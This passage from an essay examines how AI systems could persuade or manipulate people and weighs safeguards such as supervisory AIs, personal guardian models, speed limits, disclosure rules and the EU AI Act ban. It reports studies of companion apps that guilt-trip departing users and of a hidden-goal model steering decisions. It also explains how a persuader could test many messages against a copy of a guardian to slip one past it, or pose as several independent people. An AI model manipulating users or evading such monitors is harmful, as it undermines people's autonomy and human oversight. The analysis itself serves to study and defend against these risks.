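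Companions can still create attachment, and their design affects how much. In a four-week experiment reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers adjusted a model internally so that it sought a closer relationship with its users or avoided one. Users grew more attached to the relationship-seeking versions, and most attached to the moderately relationship-seeking ones. Distress at the idea of separation rose by about 2 percentage points a week on average, and faster with the relationship-seeking versions, even as users came to enjoy the conversations less. The researchers note that healthy human relationships can follow the same course, as novelty fades and attachment deepens.

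Some companies also try to stop users from leaving. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to goodbyes with tactics such as making the user feel guilty. These tactics significantly increased continued use of the apps.

Research on longer use is mostly observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use to lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) notes that companions can relieve loneliness in the moment, but heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and make loneliness worse, especially for people who already have little support. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who are losing touch with friends have more reason to talk to a machine.

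These experiments lasted about a month and measured attachment and habit. None tested whether a companion can change a settled value, and all were much shorter than the several years in the fifth case.

### Handing over one's judgement

The largest study of ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and at two other institutions. They used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with it during one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgements with Claude's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

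Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe problem, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In these conversations, the chatbot usually agreed too readily with what the user already suspected, for example that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and rarely invented falsehoods itself. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

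Some users had clearly acted on what Claude told them. About 1 conversation in 2,000 contained signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users had gone on to end a relationship or confront a supposed conspirator. In about 1 conversation in 5,500, the user had acted against their own values. Some, for instance, sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

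The study found no case in which a user had taken on a value judgement that was not their own. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the researchers looked at single conversations and could detect such a change only if the user recognised it and told Claude. They would not have detected the change in the man in the fifth case, since he is glad of his new values. Most of the users who had adopted distorted beliefs did not express regret either.

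Signs of actual distortion were more common when users were emotionally attached to the chatbot or treated it as an authority. Some asked it for permission to do everyday things, or whether to shower or eat first. These links are only correlations. Someone in a crisis may become more dependent on a chatbot and also make worse decisions for other reasons.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A company that trained its system on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse without intending to. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic trains to predict which answers people will prefer, and it neither clearly encouraged nor discouraged such responses. In the rated conversations, the problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the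 researchers could not tell whether the system, its users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

### Which conditions a persuader could create by talking

Several conditions recur where people changed deeply, although no one study tested them all.

| Condition | Chinese prisons | Unification workshops | Long chatbot use | Possible through permitted inputs alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
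| Confinement and hunger | Yes | No | No | No |
| Isolation | Guards imposed it | Joiners had weaker outside ties | Heavy use can displace human contact | Partly |
| Dependence | For food and acceptance | For company and purpose | For comfort and decisions | Yes, except for physical needs |
| Repetition | Day and night for months | Days to weeks | Up to tens of thousands of messages | Yes, if the person keeps coming back |
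| Control of other sources | Almost total | Constant company during the stay | Little | Partly |
| Prior readiness | Apparently necessary | Common | Common | A persuader can look for it |

Isolation is probably the most important of these. A persuader without guards would have to talk someone out of seeing their friends, or take up so much of their time that the friendships faded. Both are possible but slow, and the friends may notice and object. However persuasive a companion is, the voter can still read the newspaper and the gambler can still talk to his wife. A system that also sorted a person's messages and chose their news would have more control over their other sources of information, especially if they had asked it to do so.

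A persuader might find it easier to imitate the group cell. Schein thought the agreement of several other people was virtually impossible to resist, because three or more people who seem to have reached the same view independently are hard to dismiss. The Chinese needed real converts to create this agreement, but an AI system could play all the members of an online group under different names, and every message would be a permitted input. The person would be wrong to treat the messages as independent, much as the voter was wrong to treat her letters as a fair sample.

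Readiness is harder to produce. Schein, Barker, and Bergson and colleagues all found deep change mostly in people who already had something that prepared them for it, such as an unresolved conflict, a religious longing or the beginning of an illness. A persuader with millions of listeners can wait for the ones who are ready. To change one particular person, it can wait for a bereavement or a divorce, and a companion that talks to that person every day would be among the first to learn of it.

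Nobody in these studies was as skilled as a superior persuader would be, and as far as anyone can tell the chatbots were not trying to lead their users to any particular belief. The record therefore does not rule out that a superior persuader could remake a chosen person who had close friends and no wish to change, but it contains no clear example of anyone doing so through permitted inputs alone.

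People outside the conversation often had a chance to interrupt it. The 13-year-old girl's parents found the messages after they took away her phone. To continue for three more months, a persuader would first have had to get her to hide the phone or convince her parents that nothing was wrong.

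## Rules for protecting a person from persuasion

The 13-year-old girl's parents protected her by taking away her phone, which stopped every message without anyone having to decide which ones were harmful. The strictest proposal for dealing with superior persuaders has the same advantage. More selective safeguards let people keep hearing useful things, but someone has to decide what to let through.

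### Forbidding superhuman systems to communicate

Dalrymple's criterion permits most advertising, because only abnormal or overwhelming inputs count as crossing a boundary. To guard against superpersuasion, he also suggests in the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* that autonomous superhuman systems should not communicate with people at all. Supervisory AIs of about human ability, running in isolation, would examine each action these systems proposed and reject any they could interpret as a message with real content. The systems might still repair bridges or run chemical plants.

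The supervisors would have a fairly easy job, because a human-level judge can usually recognize a superhuman argument as an argument, even if the judge can't tell whether it is sound.

If superhuman systems were behind the five cases, this rule would stop the advertisement, the selected facts and the companion, but also the warning about the bridge. It might miss the flicker, because flashing light has no meaning for a supervisor to find. People would still need limits on light.

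The rule has a serious drawback, since much of what people would want from a superhuman system is information, such as a diagnosis or an explanation of what it is about to do. The rule also does not prevent all influence, because actions can change people without carrying any message. For example, a system that ran a town's buses could cut the route a man takes to see his brother.

Someone would also have to decide which systems count as superhuman. The AI systems that out-persuaded champion debaters are worse than people at some other tasks, so the rule might not cover them. The rule also works only if developers follow it. One commenter replied to Dalrymple that a ban is probably not an option, because countries are already using such technology in economic warfare and advertisers have a direct incentive to break the rule. The commenter wanted something that would help protect people against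 anyone.

### A guardian for each person

Another contributor to that discussion wanted to use technology to strengthen people's membranes and their ability to defend themselves. One way would be to give each person a guardian, an AI system that reads what reaches her and warns her about it or filters it.

*LLM Wardens* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment on guardians that only warn, leaving users free to ignore the advice. 120 people made four kinds of decision with the help of a language model that had a hidden goal. The model steered their decisions toward that goal 65.4% of the time. The figure fell to 30.4% when a second model watched the conversation and privately advised the user whenever it detected manipulation. Some of the remaining 30% might have chosen that option anyway.

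A guardian could in principle help with all four harmful cases and let the friend's call through. It could check a video for dangerous flashing before playing it. It could point out to the gambler that the offers come only after he has lost money late at night, and tell the voter how rare the accidents are. It could keep a record of what the companion's user cared about in the first year and show it to him in the fifth.

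One objection is that using a guardian to screen messages requires the guardian and the persuader to be roughly equal in capability. Suppose a guardian misses only 1 manipulative message in 1,000. A persuader who has a copy of the guardian can write 1,000 different messages and test them in private. There is about a 63% chance that at least one gets past the copy, and the persuader can then send only that one. People with old or cheap guardians would be the easiest targets.

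A guardian also persuades its user. It would see everything she reads and advise her every day, and she would have good reason to trust it, so a guardian with aims of its own could use its influence to pursue them. *LLM Wardens* supports this worry as well as the proposal, because the second model's advice changed the outcome of about 35 decisions in every 100.

*Guardian Angels* (2026) proposes reducing this danger by making the guardian imitate its user's personality, values and preferences as closely as possible, so that its aims for her would differ less from her own. The proposal claims only that this "weakly solves" the old problem of trusting someone to act on one's behalf.

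Imitation helps less when the persuader is changing the user's values. A guardian that keeps learning from the companion's user will gradually adopt his new values and stop warning him about them, but one that keeps to the values he had on the first day will treat every later change as an attack, including changes he would have made by himself.

### Limits on speed, length and contact

The experiment with coached debaters suggests a simpler safeguard, which is to limit AI systems to the length and speed of human messages. This limit removed the AI systems' lead in the experiment, and applying it doesn't require anyone to judge what a message says.

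It doesn't make the systems harmless, though. The limited systems were still as persuasive as the coached debaters and held people's attention as well as the unrestricted systems did, with 6.4 exchanges per conversation compared with 6.5.

Instructing a model is not enough to enforce a limit on message length. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the models how long their messages should be, some regularly wrote too much and others too little. The researchers had to adjust the requested length every day to get the right average. A regulator who wanted a firm limit would need software that cut messages off.

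Hackenburg and colleagues consider it possible that slower messages would give people more time to find the flaws in an argument, but their follow-up doesn't clearly support this. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner, so if the fast AI systems had worked by preventing thought, their effects should have faded faster than those of the debaters and canvassers. Instead, after several months, the AI systems retained 14% of their original effect and the human persuaders 5%.

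Under the limits, people felt that they learned less, and they enjoyed the conversations less. A patient with urgent questions would resent waiting a minute and a half for each short reply. People also rated the limited systems 7.5 points more human-like, so a speed limit could make it harder for them to notice that they are talking to a machine.

Of the five cases, only the companion depends on long conversations. The betting company needs one short message, and the pressure group spreads its letters over a year. A daily cap on contact would affect the companion more than a limit on speed would, but even half an hour a day comes to more than 900 hours over five years. A cap may help mainly by leaving the man time for other people. A persuader could get round it by writing under several names, each keeping within the limit.

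### Disclosure and rival sources

Disclosure rules could require a persuader to reveal that it is a machine, what its goal is, or how it chose its message. These three disclosures have very different effects.

Telling people that a machine wrote a message seems to do little to make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which messages about policies moved readers' views by 9.74 points on average. Some participants saw a label naming a human or an AI author, and 94.6% of them believed it. The labels had no significant effect on how much people's views changed, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes more mixed results. In one experiment, people found arguments less persuasive under an AI label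 than under a human one, especially when the label named a human expert. In another, the label made very little difference to messages that matched the reader's personality.

Revealing the persuader's aim does not reliably help either. The gambler already knows a betting company wants him to bet. The judge knew the prosecutor wanted convictions and still convicted 30 innocent people. In Kalla's experiment, chatbots changed people far more by arguing openly than in secret.

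Revealing how the persuader chose the message would be more useful. If the offer arrived with the note "we sent this now because you have just lost money", the gambler might put down his phone. The voter would benefit most from learning that the group would have sent the same letters even if the power stations had been safe. But these are the facts a persuader most wants to hide, and a reader can't easily check them.

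Rival sources can supply what the persuader leaves out. The voter's case shows that equal time isn't enough. On her assumptions about the news, an accident report multiplies her odds of danger by 5. A reassuring report, which she expects half the time if the stations are dangerous and nine-tenths of the time if they are safe, multiplies them by 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. Suppose that a rival group sends her 12 reassuring reports to match the 12 about accidents. Starting from even odds, she ends at

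(5 × 0.556)¹² ≈ 211,000 to 1

that the stations are dangerous, because an even mixture of good and bad news is exactly what she expected from dangerous ones. The rival would have to send about 33 reassuring reports to bring her back to even odds. It would do better to send one letter explaining how both groups choose their reports.

People do need some outside help. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, whether listeners felt that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). A rival can point out false claims, but listeners may be no better at judging the rival.

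Guaranteeing access to other sources takes away little freedom, since it adds to what people may hear. It also counters isolation, one of the conditions often present when people have changed deeply. The companion's user would benefit only if he still wanted to hear from anyone else.

### The European Union's ban

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems outright. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a), has applied since 2 February 2025. The first draft covered only subliminal techniques, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the European Parliament's amendments led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive ones. Under the final text, four things must all be true:

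1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
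4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission published guidelines on how to apply the ban. They are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Commission recommends reading the ban narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

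The ban does not require anyone to have intended the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully", so it can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data. An authority can act before anyone suffers harm, but it has to show a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to significant harm. It also considers whether the company could have foreseen the harm and took reasonable precautions. A company is not responsible if a user becomes depressed because of events in his life that it could not have known about.

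The requirement of significant harm excludes many cases. Under the Commission's guidelines, authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The guidelines acknowledge that psychological harm can build up slowly and is hard to measure. The table applies the conditions to the five cases, assuming that an AI system is responsible for each.

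| Case | Forbidden technique? | Distorted decision? | Significant harm likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's warning | No | No | No |
| Horn or flicker | Doubtful | No, since the injury doesn't depend on a decision | Yes |
| Timed advertisement | Probably, if it secretly exploits his low moments | Probably | Yes, if he is likely to lose a lot |
| Selected facts | Perhaps, if the selection misleads her | Perhaps, in how she votes | Hard to show |
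| Companion | Only if it manipulates or deceives him | Hard to show, since no single decision stands out | Hard to show, since he is well and content |

The Commission's examples are consistent with this. It considers a system manipulative if the system secretly reads consumers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. It allows an AI companion to imitate human feeling to keep users engaged, as long as this is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. A companion that made people dependent and contributed to suicidal behaviour could fall under the ban.

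Older laws sometimes protect people better because they do not require significant harm. Under EU consumer law, a practice can be unlawful if it is likely to make an average consumer take a decision about a purchase that he would not otherwise have taken. Even accurate information can count as misleading if a trader presents it in a way that distorts that decision. The gambler could have a case under this law even if his losses were small. Radel-Cormann, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, notes that a separate directive on audiovisual media bans subliminal techniques in commercial communications. Neither law covers the companion's user if he is complaining about what he has come to value rather than something he bought.

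### Whether any definition can work

Two objections from the discussion under Lakin's post apply to all of these safeguards. A sceptic suspects that any precise definition of a membrane will either leave easy ways to harm a person or cover so much that it amounts to implied consent. Another commenter points out that isolating someone is one of those easy ways. A persuader could do this by talking only to the person's friends. Relying on implied consent is especially awkward for persuasion, because persuasion can produce the consent that is supposed to justify it.

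The safeguards turn out roughly as the sceptic would expect. The European ban is workable but probably permits the contented man's companion. The ban on communication stops the companion, but it also stops the friend's warning.

A commenter replied that the sceptic had not shown this for every possible definition. They expected the membrane to be one necessary part of a longer formula, which would also have to describe which kinds of interaction a being accepts. Their next conjecture partly supports the sceptic: a rule about the membrane picked at random, without considering what was inside, would very probably be either too weak to protect the inside or so strict that the rule itself did damage. But people don't have to pick rules at random, as the limits on flashing light show.

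The sceptic also sets a high standard by asking for a definition that nearly guarantees safety. Lakin's post claims only that an intact membrane would cover "a good chunk" of safety. A rule against midnight betting offers can be worth having even if it does nothing to protect people from sects.

### An adversary that finds other gaps

The other objection is that even if people close every gap they can find, a clever AI system may find others. The commenter who raised it compares this approach to keeping an AI system in a box after fixing only the faults that humans could discover. One example of a gap is that someone who wanted to hurt a man called Steve could create minds he would care about and hurt them without telling him, which would change nothing inside his membrane.

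This is a serious problem for any safeguard that relies on a list of forbidden methods. Suppose five safeguards each stop half of all manipulative messages. If their failures were unrelated, only about 3% of messages would get past all five. But a persuader can search for a message that passes all five and send it every time, so adding more safeguards of the same kind may help much less than this calculation suggests.

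However, the commenter applies this argument only to a clever system that is already trying to hurt Steve, and concedes that membranes might still be useful against other dangers. Most of the influence in the five cases involves no intent to harm. The betting company wants money, and a companion may be trained to prolong conversation without being trained to hurt its user. If a rule makes manipulation less profitable than honest service, a company like this may stop manipulating people rather than look for a way around the rule.

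Another participant pointed out that people usually make dangerous things safe by layering simple measures, as foresters do with firebreaks, and assuming that some will fail. Measures against persuasion should be as different from each other as possible, because a message that deceives a guardian does not also lengthen the daily time limit or stop a man's sister from visiting him.

For protection against a system that does want to hurt someone, the commenter who imagined Steve would look instead to what developers build the system to want. One suggestion is to give each person real influence over the preferences an AI system adopts about her. This would help only if developers succeeded in building such a system, and it would not restrain anyone who built a different one.

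### When the protector decides what a person hears

A safeguard can also be too strong. Prison guards in Peking allowed their captives only Communist newspapers, and this control over their sources of information helped make thought reform possible. A guardian that filters everything its user reads has similar control, even if she installed it herself and it is meant to help her.

A filter that blocks whatever a person would not already choose can influence them as much as a persuader can, by keeping them from changing. Daniel, for example, fell asleep at a jazz concert and later learned to love the music. If a guardian had studied his tastes that night, it would have correctly found that he had shown no interest in jazz, and it might have kept the music away from him for good.

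A guardian might also push its user towards what is good for her. The Commission's guidelines describe a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking, and conclude that the ban does not apply because the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm. Most smokers might be grateful, but the same reasoning would allow a guardian to change many of its user's other habits without her noticing, provided that her health improved.

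The companies that supply guardians would gain power too. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever builds the most persuasive systems could influence public debate by deciding which positions those systems argue for. If most people relied on guardians from two or three companies, those companies could have as much influence by deciding which arguments to hold back, and nobody would notice that those arguments were missing.

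A guardian that only advises is less dangerous than one that blocks, because its user can still read the message and disagree. A guardian that has to block something can keep a list of what it withheld, which the user can show to a friend or to a guardian from another company. These precautions make a guardian less dangerous but also less protective, because a user who asks to see a missionary's withheld letters should get them, and may then convert.
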